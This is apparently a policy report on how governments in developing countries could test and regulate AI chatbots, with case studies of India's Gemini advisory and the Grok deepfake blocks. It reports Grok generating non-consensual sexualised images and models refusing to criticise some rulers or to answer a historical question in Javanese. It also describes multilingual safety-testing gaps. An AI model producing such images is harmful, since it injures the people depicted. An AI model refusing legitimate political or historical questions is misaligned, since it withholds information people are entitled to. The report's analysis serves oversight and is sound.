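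These groups lack steady money. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on grants, credits or other temporary arrangements, and SAfriSenti relied on volunteers to label its data. Such a group can publish a careful study of one model in one year but will struggle to repeat it for every new model.

A government can provide that money without doing the testing. In the Gujarat experiment, private firms did the audits and engineering colleges re-checked them. The state required the audits, received the reports and punished the worst polluters.

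## Who knows, and who decides, what counts as harm in a country?

In Gujarat, private firms could do the auditing because the state had already set a limit on how much dust a chimney may emit. Nobody has set a similar limit on what a chatbot may say about caste or a disputed election. Someone has to, and knowing the most about the subject does not automatically make a person the right one to decide.

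### Knowing and ruling

Suppose a contractor in Tamil Nadu tells a developer that a word is a caste slur. She knows who uses it and how badly it hurts, and the developer should believe her. But her knowledge doesn't settle whether a chatbot must refuse to write the word. A novelist may want a cruel character to use it, and a lawyer may need to translate a threat that contains it. The decision affects everyone who uses the chatbot, and nobody gave the contractor the right to make it for them.

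The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing more entitles someone to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan over whether voters who understand economics should have more say, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On his view, expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. A freelancer whom a Californian company pays by the hour would not pass that test in India, even if she spoke excellent Tamil.

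*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates the question of whether an AI system pursues the right objectives from the question of who has the right to set them. At present developers set them, in documents such as Anthropic's usage policy. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined the usual ways of giving a model its values, such as training it on people's ratings or writing it a constitution. According to a summary by the philosophy lab MINT, *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), they concluded that none of these makes a model's answers politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree about morals.

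No one has to decide whether a plain mistake, such as the wrong time for a dose of medicine, counts as harm. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* for one worldwide standard on weapons instructions and child sexual abuse material, and for local decisions on matters such as caste slurs. Governments can therefore claim a special role in a fairly narrow area, which includes insults, religion, politics, history and privacy.

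### What a government can see

A government might also know things that a contractor doesn't. By living in the country, a contractor picks up a lot of local knowledge beyond the language, such as how scam callers open a conversation and which rumours are going round before an election. But she can't read the state's unpublished files.

| Subject | What a contractor can find out | What a public body may also have |
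|---|---|---|
| Law | Published laws and court judgments | The regulator's own reading of an unclear rule |
| Clinics | What nearby clinics stock and advise | National stock figures, and reports of poisonings and side effects |
| Elections | Dates, procedures and current rumours | Complaints and incident reports from polling stations |
| Fraud | Tricks that friends and family have met | Police complaints, and banks' reports to the central bank |
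| Violence | News reports and local memory | Case files on the threats that came before an attack |

These records would help most in choosing what to test. A contractor writing 50 prompts about fraud will write about the scams she has heard of. A police unit with 10,000 complaints could rank scams by money lost and make sure the test covers the worst.

This advantage is mostly potential, as Kenya's M-Pesa tasks showed. A testing body in one ministry may have no right to see another's files, and patients' records should be hard to get. Victims of small frauds often complain to the phone company or to nobody, so the company may have better data than the police.

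The gaps in state records also follow a pattern. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI rules in North Carolina, found that the rules in force concern what the state can see. The only remedy lawmakers had enacted deals with harm that has a deliberate offender and a named victim. Fraud fits that description and produces a case file. If an automated welfare system wrongly cuts off a family's payments, there may be no deliberate offender and no case file, and the state itself caused the harm.

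### A safe model in an unsafe place

Liz Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) bases its argument on harms of this sort. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research group, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes what a model can do, such as deceive people or help with a biological weapon, from what happens once an institution uses it among particular people. State evaluators mostly test capabilities. Her examples of harm in use include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. She cites the UN's scientific panel as reporting that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

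A model can therefore pass every test of frontier dangers and still hurt people where it is deployed, because harm also depends on the people and institutions there. Orembo adds that the usual safety measures assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, and a press that will report failures. A company's transparency report can lead to a lawsuit or a scandal in a country that has these things, but may have no effect in one that doesn't.

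The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since a test for help with weapons won't find a mistranslated drug name. The second half has more consequences for testers, because some of the harms Orembo lists don't appear in a model's answers at all. A tester could send a welfare system a thousand prompts without discovering that people have no way to appeal its decisions. Someone has to look at the office that uses the system, which a contractor can't do through a chat window.

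A state evaluator could look inside that office, but it might be reluctant to embarrass another ministry. Orembo wants civil society groups to be part of any African testing system, because they work with the people affected and often see these harms before officials do. Her argument supports testing in the place of use more strongly than it supports leaving the testing to governments.

### Whose harms the tests count

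Most existing tests were not designed around local harms. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety, and scored each safety benchmark from 0 to 2 on its categories of harm. Twelve got 0 for applying a Western list everywhere, eight got 1 for adding local items to a Western list, and seven got 2 for taking their categories from the place itself. The average was 0.81.

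Mustafa scored all the benchmarks, and Wu rescored a sample without seeing Mustafa's scores. They agreed only moderately overall but most about local harm categories, so the count is probably close to right.

One of the twelve, CultureGuard, replaced American social security numbers with India's Aadhaar identity numbers but kept the Western list of harms. FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark with full marks, tests for values such as benevolence and harmony. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53 per cent of the FLAMES prompts, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 per cent on two other Chinese benchmarks. The FLAMES prompts were also trickier, so local values explain only part of the gap.

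People outside government can write local categories of harm. More than 20 institutions built AfriHate, which covers hate speech in 15 African languages, and 30 Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items of BengaliMoralBench by hand. The need for local definitions of harm therefore does not by itself make a state evaluator necessary.

Local definitions aren't neutral either. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) added seven Indonesian categories to an existing list of safety risks after consulting experts and reading earlier research. Most Indonesians would probably accept some of these, such as insults to a religion or false accounts of a traditional ceremony. Another category covers answers that misuse Pancasila, the state's founding ideology, to justify violence or discrimination. Another covers support for any region that wants to leave Indonesia, which the model should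 refuse to give. A Papuan who wants independence would consider that refusal harmful. The researchers work at universities, not for the state, but they still classed support for secession as a safety risk.

### The case for governments

A government's best claim to decide what counts as harm is that countries already make such rulings. Parliaments and regulators decide what counts as hate speech, what an advertisement may promise about a medicine, and which court records the public may read. Citizens who lose such an argument can accept the result because they had a vote and will have another. If no national authority decides, somebody else's rules apply, as when Canada's grader judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law. A developer that consulted the public instead would have to choose whom to ask, and that choice would determine many of the answers.

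The right to decide what counts as harm belongs to parliaments, courts and regulators more than to testing bodies. Voters did not choose the official who marks a chatbot's answer unacceptable, and most AI safety institutes have no legal power to make rulings. An official's judgement that an answer breaks the country's data protection law carries weight because of that law, but an official's view that an answer is offensive might carry no more weight than a sociologist's.

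### When the government is the subject

The claim is weakest when a chatbot's answer concerns the government itself. In February 2024 an Indian minister attacked Google because its Gemini chatbot had said that some people accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of policies characterised as fascist. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics. Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024) quotes the deputy IT minister's response: "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law."

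A week after the attack, on 1 March, the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "unreliable" AI tools to Indian users. With a general election weeks away, it also told them not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections. According to *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the advisory followed an earlier one on deepfakes, so the row over Gemini was probably not the only cause. But under this rule, the ministry that had just rebuked Google would have decided whether Gemini was reliable enough for Indians to use.

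The ministry dropped the permission requirement on 15 March. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the quick withdrawal as a sign of agility, but it is weaker evidence that India protects criticism of its leaders. The complaints IAPP records were about the burden on startups and undefined terms such as "untested", and the ministry could address both without giving up control of political answers. The replacement advisory kept the clause on elections. Neither advisory was binding law, though both threatened prosecution.

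In other countries the restriction stayed in place. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some content from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities cited insults to President Erdogan, the republic's founder and religious values. A judge's approval is thus a poor safeguard where the law makes insulting the president a crime. Lucas and colleagues cite a Freedom House count of at least 22 countries that require platforms to use automated moderation against speech their governments dislike.

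Governments of rich democracies face the same temptation. The US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov site on 29 September 2026, and at first it contradicted President Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it soon stopped answering some political questions but still corrected other claims by Trump. The reason for the change is not public.

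#### Refusals that nobody ordered

Models sometimes refuse requests to criticise rulers, even without instructions to do so. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In the study, Claude would make a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles, but not one criticising Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A Thai state evaluator might well mark the refusal about the king as correct, since Thai law punishes insults to him with prison.

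Indonesia may be an even better example. Lucas and colleagues report that a student who asked in Javanese about the mass killings of 1965–66 got a refusal, while the same question in English got a full answer. The Indonesian army and its allies killed at least half a million people accused of communism, and the government that followed suppressed the history for three decades.

The evidence for this refusal is weak, however. Lucas and colleagues name the model as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, and they credit the example to *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which contains no question about the killings. That study sent GPT-4 malicious requests machine-translated into other languages. It did find GPT-4 much less safe in Javanese, where 34 per cent of its relevant answers were harmful, against 2 per cent or less in nine languages with plenty of digital text.

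Anyone who speaks Javanese could check the refusal in an afternoon, but it is harder to say who would report it. A contractor working from a list of harmful requests would never ask the question, and a state evaluator in Jakarta might prefer that the model refuse. Benchmarks would rarely catch it either, since Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

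### The main language and the others

Governments also tend to test in official languages. Kenya's work for the International Network was in Swahili, although Kenyans speak dozens of other languages. Shen and colleagues' experiment included two of them, Kamba and Luo. GPT-4 gave irrelevant replies to 35 per cent of the Kamba requests, the worst result of any language tested, and to 25 per cent of the Luo ones. The translation software may have garbled some of the requests, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Even so, a good result in Swahili would be weak evidence that a model gives sound medical advice in Kamba.

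The gap can be very wide within a single city. Mustafa and Wu report that WildGuard, a program that flags harmful text, scored 79 out of 100 in Singlish, Singapore's English creole, and 2 in Tamil, which is also spoken there. The scores come from RabakBench, a benchmark made in Singapore, where Mustafa and Wu credit government investment with some of the progress. A state can therefore test AI well in its minorities' languages if it chooses to.

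### Other claimants

Communities have a good claim to define the harms that fall on them. Lucas and colleagues want them to write the local rules, and point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, through which Māori communities kept control of their language data. But it is hard to decide who speaks for a community. AraSafe, a benchmark of Arabic prompts, had contributors from eight countries, but about two-thirds came from Egypt. Groups within a country also disagree. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites an experiment in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did.

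Civil society groups can criticise a minister, which makes them better than a state evaluator on political subjects. But their decisions bind no one, so if two groups disagree about whether a joke about a prophet is acceptable, neither has a reason to give way.

Courts can settle such a dispute and must usually give reasons. But they are slow and decide only the cases people bring, so a harm that no victim can afford to litigate never reaches them.

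Regional bodies may be the most practical way to find failures. Orembo proposes a safety institute under the African Union, because few of the continent's 54 countries could build one alone. A regional institute could test Hausa for Nigeria and Niger together, and any single government would find it harder to suppress a report. It would be less suited to ruling on local harm, because some member governments censor and members' laws on privacy, blasphemy and defamation differ.

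A national government is therefore hard to replace when a ruling has to bind everyone in the country. In other cases its judgement is one among several, and people will trust it only if they can see how the government reached it.

### What would make a state's judgement trustworthy

Published criteria would help most. A testing body should state in advance what it will mark as harmful and which law or public decision that rests on. India's first advisory lacked such clarity, so a company could not tell which tools counted as untested. The criteria should also list what a model must answer, including questions about past atrocities and accusations against people in office. Outsiders could then check whether the body ever marks a refusal as a failure. If it never does, it is probably helping to censor. When a chatbot answers questions about the current government, a testing body would do better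 to publish the answers and let others judge them.

People also need a way to appeal. *Between Niti and Nyaya* found that North Carolina could place a duty on an agency without giving residents any right to invoke it. The agency could meet every internal requirement without the person affected ever learning that it had used AI. A testing institute could make the same mistake by adopting a careful code of conduct with no procedure for complaints. A historian should be able to challenge the rule that made a chatbot refuse a question, and a group should be able to challenge the institute for leaving a slur against it off its list. Someone outside the institute and its ministry should hear these appeals.

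The choice of graders matters as well. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and only its members recognise a certain insult. If an institute picks five graders at random, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them belongs to the minority, and less than a 1 per cent chance that most of them do. A majority vote would almost always pass the insult, and a bigger random panel would pass it even more often. Reserving one of the five seats for the minority would not be enough, because that grader would lose four to one. The institute would also have to publish split votes or let that grader's objection trigger a review. Adding a third grader for every answer in the earlier ten-language example would take 700 hours and cost about $14,000.

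## Can a developing country make a developer act on a finding?

If a Kenyan institute publishes fair criteria, hears appeals and then rules that a chatbot's Swahili advice about labour pains is dangerous, the developer can still leave the chatbot unchanged. Most state evaluators have no legal power to oppose this, but their governments do. A ministry can block a website, a regulator can fine a company, a hospital service can refuse to buy a product, and a court can order a company to change its product. A finding has an effect only if the testers can get a body with one of these powers to use it.

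### Testers and their governments

India's AI Safety Institute has no power over developers. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the government's AI policy, assign it technical validation and safety research. Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* reports that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies and leave enforcement to existing regulators. If the institute found that a model gave dangerous medical answers in Telugu, it would have to persuade one of those regulators to act under a law that Parliament probably wrote for another purpose.

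Kenya has people who test models for the government but no regulator for AI. A bill that had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026 would create one, an AI commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the commissioner could inspect systems and records, demand information from AI providers, summon witnesses and impose fines. The same office would audit AI systems already in use, so a tester who found a failure could pass it to a colleague with legal powers. But the bill is only a proposal, and Gichana (2026) notes in *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* that it is stricter than the flexible, principles-based rules that other countries now favour.

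Kenya's courts have already acted against a technology company. In 2023, Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded, scanned Kenyans' eyes in exchange for cryptocurrency. The government suspended it that August. After the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal non-profit, sued, the High Court ruled in May 2025 that the company had to delete the data. Unlike a chatbot developer, though, Worldcoin needed staff and scanning devices in Kenya. Petitioners have since told the court that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI systems threatens rights such as privacy, and iAfrica reports that the court issued an order in response on 6 February 2026.

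A government can also act as a customer. A health ministry that wants a chatbot for its clinics can write a Swahili safety test into the contract and refuse to pay until the chatbot passes. This needs no new law, and if the developer refuses, the ministry can buy from someone else. But the contract protects only the patients who use that chatbot, and many more people will use a free one at home.

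### The action against Grok

The clearest recent case of governments using these powers involved images rather than language. In late December 2025, people discovered that Grok, which is built into the social network X, would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or sexual poses and post the results publicly. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. According to its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Software classified 2 per cent of the images as showing people aged 18 or under.

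India acted first, and did not need to block anything. On 2 January its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to review Grok's safeguards, remove illegal images and report back. Live Law's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) explains that X stood to lose its protection under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post only if they meet certain duties. The ministry was reportedly dissatisfied with X's first answer and asked for more, according to Mondaq's *Concerns mount around AI guardrails as Grok goes on an undressing spree* (2026). By 11 January X had blocked about 3,500 items, deleted more than 600 accounts and admitted its mistake, according to government sources cited in Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026).

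Malaysia went further. Its communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, citing a law that bans obscene and offensive material online. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report bad images, and the regulator found that this did not address the tool's design, according to TechNode Global (2026). The regulator blocked Grok on 11 January.

Indonesia had blocked it the day before. According to ANTARA, the state news agency, the legal basis was a 2020 ministerial regulation that lets the government cut off platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January.

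xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", but it took the regulators more seriously. On 15 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothes on X, for any user anywhere. In places where such pictures are illegal, it would also stop users from generating them from scratch. So the protection people got depended partly on their own country's law.

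The three governments restored access within about three weeks:

| Country | Blocked | Access restored | What the government accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | xAI's commitments, after a technical assessment by several agencies |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | X's explanations and "initial assurances" at a meeting |
| Indonesia | 10 January | from 1 February | a letter from X promising technical limits, tighter policies and a procedure for incidents |

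All three said they would keep monitoring Grok. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that the Indonesian ministry threatened to block Grok again if it found violations.

It is hard to say how much of X's retreat the Asian governments caused. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Grok had already limited image editing to paying users before the blocks. On 12 January Britain's media regulator opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue. X may have feared the fine more than losing Malaysia. Still, only Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok when X announced its changes.

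#### Did anyone test Grok?

Testing played little part in these governments' decisions to act. India's ministry relied on reports, some of them from members of parliament. Malaysia's regulator had received 17 complaints, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Indonesia came closest to claiming a test when an official cited "initial findings" that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photographs of Indonesians, but the official did not explain how the ministry had reached them. Outsiders did measure Grok's output. AI Forensics released its figures three days after India sent its notice, and another analysis, which Bloomberg reported, found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day in late December, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Both analyses counted pictures Grok had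 already made for users and did not test its safeguards.

The Grok images were on a public network, so the governments didn't need a test to find them. They would not have learned about bad medical advice in private chats this way. The Grok case is therefore good evidence that developing countries can make a company act once a failure is public and shocking, but weak evidence that they can do it for failures that only testers can find.

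Testing would have helped more when the governments decided whether to let Grok back in. By 13 and 14 January the share of Grok's images on X showing minimal clothing had fallen below 10 per cent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), but people could still make far more explicit pictures on Grok's own app and website. Nine Reuters reporters then tried Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that it produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same requests.

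Those reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results can't show whether X kept its promises in Malaysia. At three minutes a prompt, somebody in Kuala Lumpur could have repeated the 43 attempts in about two hours. The Malaysian and Indonesian announcements don't mention any such test. The Philippine agencies did make an assessment, but they based their conclusion on information from xAI, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit deepfakes still on Grok's platform.

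Indonesia's power to block also worries people with no connection to Grok. Two Indonesian groups that monitor censorship, SAFEnet and Remotivi, counted 127 social media items that platforms had restricted or removed by 8 November 2026, and attributed 94 to requests from the same ministry. According to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026), the ministry offered to compare records and said it was preparing a system to notify the public before it cuts off access. Outsiders could use a published test to tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

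### The precedent of crash tests

Carmakers crash-test their own cars, much as AI developers red-team their own models, but outside tests can still reveal poor protection. In 2014 Global NCAP, a British charity that gives cars star ratings based on crash tests, tested some of the most popular small cars in India. The Suzuki-Maruti Alto, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo all scored zero stars for protecting adults. The Maruti Suzuki Swift also scored zero later that year, although the version Suzuki sold in Europe had airbags as standard and had earned five stars there.

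Suzuki evidently knew how to build a safe Swift, but the Indian version was legal without airbags, and the cheaper car sold well. The crash test was therefore valuable mainly because it informed people outside Suzuki.

Publicity quickly led Volkswagen to stop selling the Polo without airbags in India, and the version with two airbags scored four stars. Other makers replied, correctly, that their cars met Indian law. India then made new models pass frontal and side crash tests from October 2017 and existing models from October 2019, and later required airbags for the driver and then the front passenger. Officials had been working on crash standards before 2014, so Global NCAP was not solely responsible for the change, but its results made the old rules hard to defend.

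The combination raised standards unevenly. Tata, whose Nano had scored zero, earned five stars for its Nexon in 2018 and advertised the rating. Maruti Suzuki's S-Presso, launched in 2019 under the new rules, scored zero in 2020. Global NCAP crashed cars at 64 kilometres an hour and the legal test used 56, so a car could meet the legal minimum and still score badly. In 2023 the Indian government started its own voluntary star rating programme, Bharat NCAP.

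A chatbot rating would probably move companies less than a car rating does. People spend months' or years' wages on a car and may check its star rating first, but they open a free chatbot without comparing it with anything. A car also stays on sale for years, so its rating remains useful, whereas developers replace models every few months. The car example is more useful to AI for how it divided the work, with a charity producing the embarrassing findings and the state, which alone had the power, turning them into a rule for every carmaker.

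### When does a company comply?

A company that counts only money will fix a failure when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of a penalty if the company does nothing, *L* is the cost of the penalty, and *C* is the cost of the fix.

Suppose a country has 2 million users worth $2 a year each to a developer, a market of $4 million a year. A 10 per cent risk of losing that market for a year then costs the developer $400,000 on average. The fix in the earlier example (three engineers for two months) cost $150,000, so it would be worth making. With other assumptions, it stops being worth making:

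| Penalty | Loss to the developer | Value of a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the market for a year, users worth $2 each | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Losing the market for a year, users worth $0.60 each | $1.2 million | $120,000 |
| Losing the market for 22 days, users worth $2 each | $241,000 | $24,000 |
| Highest court fine in Kenya's bill (5 million shillings) | about $39,000 | $3,900 |

The $0.60 figure comes from the earlier example, in which one user in a hundred paid for the chatbot. Even that may be too high, because answering questions costs the developer money. If it spends $1 a year on each user, a market that brings in $2 per user is worth only half as much, and a country where almost everyone uses the free version may be worth nothing until its users start paying.

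Indonesia blocked Grok for about 22 days. If developers expect blocks of that length, a company that can fix a failure quickly is better off waiting for a government to complain. Once a block begins, the developer loses money every day until it pays for the fix, so blocks are more effective at getting failures fixed than at preventing them.

A fine for past harm doesn't disappear when the company fixes the problem, so it should do more to prevent harm, but it has to be large. If the risk of being fined is 10 per cent, a $150,000 fix is financially worthwhile only when the fine is above $1.5 million. Kenya's proposed maximum is far below that, though directors who knew of an offence and did nothing could also go to prison for up to two years. The threat of prison would worry a company with an office in Nairobi more than one without. Developing countries can impose larger fines. In July 2024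 Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million over WhatsApp's handling of personal data, more than 5,000 times Kenya's proposed maximum.

#### A legal duty to test

Small fines can still enforce a cheaper duty. Kenya's bill would make providers assess the risks of AI in fields such as healthcare before they deploy it, and regulations could require the assessment to include a test in Swahili. Testing one language costs about $4,800 even without help from AI. If the fine for skipping the test were $39,000, a developer would save money by testing once the chance of being fined exceeded about one in eight.

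A company could easily be more likely to be punished for a missing test than for a harmful answer. To punish a harmful answer, a regulator has to find it, show that it was harmful and connect it to the company, whereas it can establish that a test is missing by asking for the report. The voluntary commitments from New Delhi lack this mechanism, because a company that ignores them loses almost nothing (*L* is close to zero).

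The low price of testing helps a government here, even though it leaves the government little to sell, because a developer can hardly call $4,800 an unreasonable burden. A duty to test also means that a developer can't avoid finding problems by not looking for them. Once it has a report of 40 dangerous answers in Swahili, the regulator can ask what it did about them.

There are two objections. The duty would burden a Nairobi startup more than OpenAI, so the law might need to exempt small firms or let them rely on the developer's test. And a developer that chooses its own tester could pick a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did. Indonesia's new rules on children and social media have a similar weakness. Mathai (2026) reports in *‘Grading own homework’* that the rules leave platforms to find and remove under-age accounts themselves, with no regulator to check. The platforms removed 4.8 million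 accounts, but parents can't tell from that figure how many under-age accounts remain.

### Limits of regulatory leverage

Companies can withdraw a service rather than comply. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, and Canada is a much richer market than Kenya. Threats to leave are sometimes bluffs. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld the $220 million fine in 2025, Meta warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but it stayed. Nigeria has tens of millions of Facebook users, though, and a country with 200,000 chatbot users could not count on the same outcome.

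A company's home government may also step in to protect it. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes intense American pressure on European regulators to enforce their platform rules less strictly. Kenya, which sells most of its clothing exports to the United States, would find such pressure harder to resist than Canada or the EU. The countries that blocked Grok ran less risk of it, because few American officials wanted to defend sexualised pictures of children. A fine over a chatbot's answers about an election would probably meet more American opposition.

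Governments have even less leverage over developers of open-weight models. Blocking the developer's website doesn't stop copies already running in clinics, schools and phone apps, and the developer may earn nothing in the country. A regulator can still act against the local firm that uses the model. That firm can switch to another model or add safeguards, but it usually can't retrain the one it has.

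The most awkward limit on blocking a service is that people need it. Malaysians lost little when they couldn't use Grok for 12 days, because they had several other chatbots. Suppose instead that 2 million people rely on one chatbot for medical questions, and a test finds that it gives dangerous advice in 2 per cent of its answers about pregnancy. A block would also take away the other 98 per cent, and a woman who lives a day's walk from a clinic might have nothing better. Officials and the developer both know this, so the threat of a block is less believable and *p* falls in the model.

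A narrower order would be easier to carry out. The Philippines lifted its ban after xAI promised to remove image manipulation, according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), so Filipinos regained access to the rest of the chatbot. A health regulator could similarly order a developer to answer questions about labour pains with a warning and a clinic's phone number until the model improves. Users would lose little, and a tester could check compliance by asking the chatbot such a question.

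### Joint action by regional groups

Small countries can make themselves a bigger market by acting together. Ten countries with 2 million users each, at $2 per user per year, are a $40 million market, and a 10 per cent risk of losing it for a year is an expected loss of $4 million to the developer. The cost of the fix grows much more slowly as countries join, especially where neighbours share a language. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all demanded better Swahili answers, the developer would need to do the work only once.

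However, a joint threat works only if the developer believes the group will carry it out, and each member has a reason to let the others take the risk. A government hoping for a data centre may drop out. Groups are also slow. The EU has some of the strongest platform laws in the world, but its investigation of Grok, opened on 26 January, was still unresolved in early December. In the United States, two state attorneys general did not sue Musk's companies until late November, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, by contrast, had imposed and ended their blocks by the start of February.

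Those three countries all belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose guide to AI governance is voluntary, and each acted under its own law. They still got some of the benefit of joint action, because the blocks came within a week of one another and X had to deal with all of them at once. Regional groups could make such timing more deliberate by agreeing on one set of tests and sharing the results, while leaving each government to decide its own penalty. If testers in Nigeria found a failure in Hausa, the regulators in Nigeria and Niger would then learn of it at the same time. Neither government would have to wait for the other, and a developer that settled with one would still have to answer to the other.

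## Which parts of the work should a government testing body keep?

If a law requires developers to test in Swahili, the developers do most of the testing, and the government's testers mainly have to check whether their reports are true. This is much less work than testing every model from scratch, and a small team can manage it if it hands off the tasks that others do as well or better.

| Task | Who does it best | Why |
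|---|---|---|
| Translating prompts | AI tool, with a contractor checking | Correcting a translation takes a speaker less time than writing one |
| Writing native prompts | Contractors for routine subjects, universities and civil society groups for local harms | Social workers and journalists see harms that a freelancer may not |
| Grading answers | Contractors, with an AI judge where it has proved reliable | The work is large and repetitive |
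| Setting harm criteria | The state, through parliament and regulators | The rules have to bind everyone in the country |
| Holding secret test sets | State evaluator | A university wants to publish its prompts, and a contractor may reuse them for another client |
| Re-checking company results | State evaluator, which hires contractors to grade | The company must not choose who checks it |
| Collecting incident reports | State evaluator and a civil society group, separately | The state can order hospitals to report, but people it has harmed may not trust it |
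| Testing in dangerous fields | State evaluator with vetted experts, probably a regional one | The questions themselves are dangerous, and few experts speak the language |
| Certifying for public purchase | Private firms that the state approves | The state is the buyer but rarely has the staff to test every product |

### Prompts and grading

Writing good native prompts takes more skill and time than a small institute can spare. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 Partnership on AI report by Dias, describes how the Indian group Tattle Civic Tech brought together social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities to produce about 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sexual crimes. Some were adapted from an international test and the rest were new. Before running any experiments, another Indian team adapting an American test of social bias checked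 the original questions by hand, hired people to judge their relevance, translated them into seven languages, had translators verify the translations and devised new ways of scoring.

A university or civil society group can spend months writing test prompts, and once it publishes them, any developer or government can use them. The government can probably contribute most by funding this work.

Contractors can do the grading too, but somebody should check where AI judges are reliable enough to help. Adan and colleagues point out that the AI judges in the International Network's agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. A testing body could measure how often the common AI judges are wrong in its country's languages and publish the error rates. This takes a few hundred graded answers per language and would help every company and ministry that relies on such a judge.

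### The developers' invitation

Developers themselves want governments involved in testing for dangerous fields. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, covers tests in languages other than English. These tests check whether a model would help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or with advanced cyberattacks. The Forum acknowledges that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a handful of languages with plenty of digital text. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of more than 7,000 languages.

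These tests are harder to run than a list of harmful requests because testers have to measure how much a model adds to what the user could have done without it. A Hausa test therefore needs a baseline of what a Hausa speaker could find by searching the web in Hausa. Testers also have to account for local conditions, since an answer that looks harmless elsewhere may help an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

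The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons why developers can't easily buy this work:

- Testers need both deep technical expertise and native fluency, and few people have both.
- The questions can contain dangerous information, and every translator, translation service or data-work platform that handles them is another place from which they could leak.
- Export controls, which restrict the transfer of weapons-related technology, may limit who can see the questions and in which countries.

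It concludes that state evaluators are "natural partners for native-language evaluation development", because they can bring the experts together and provide secure facilities.

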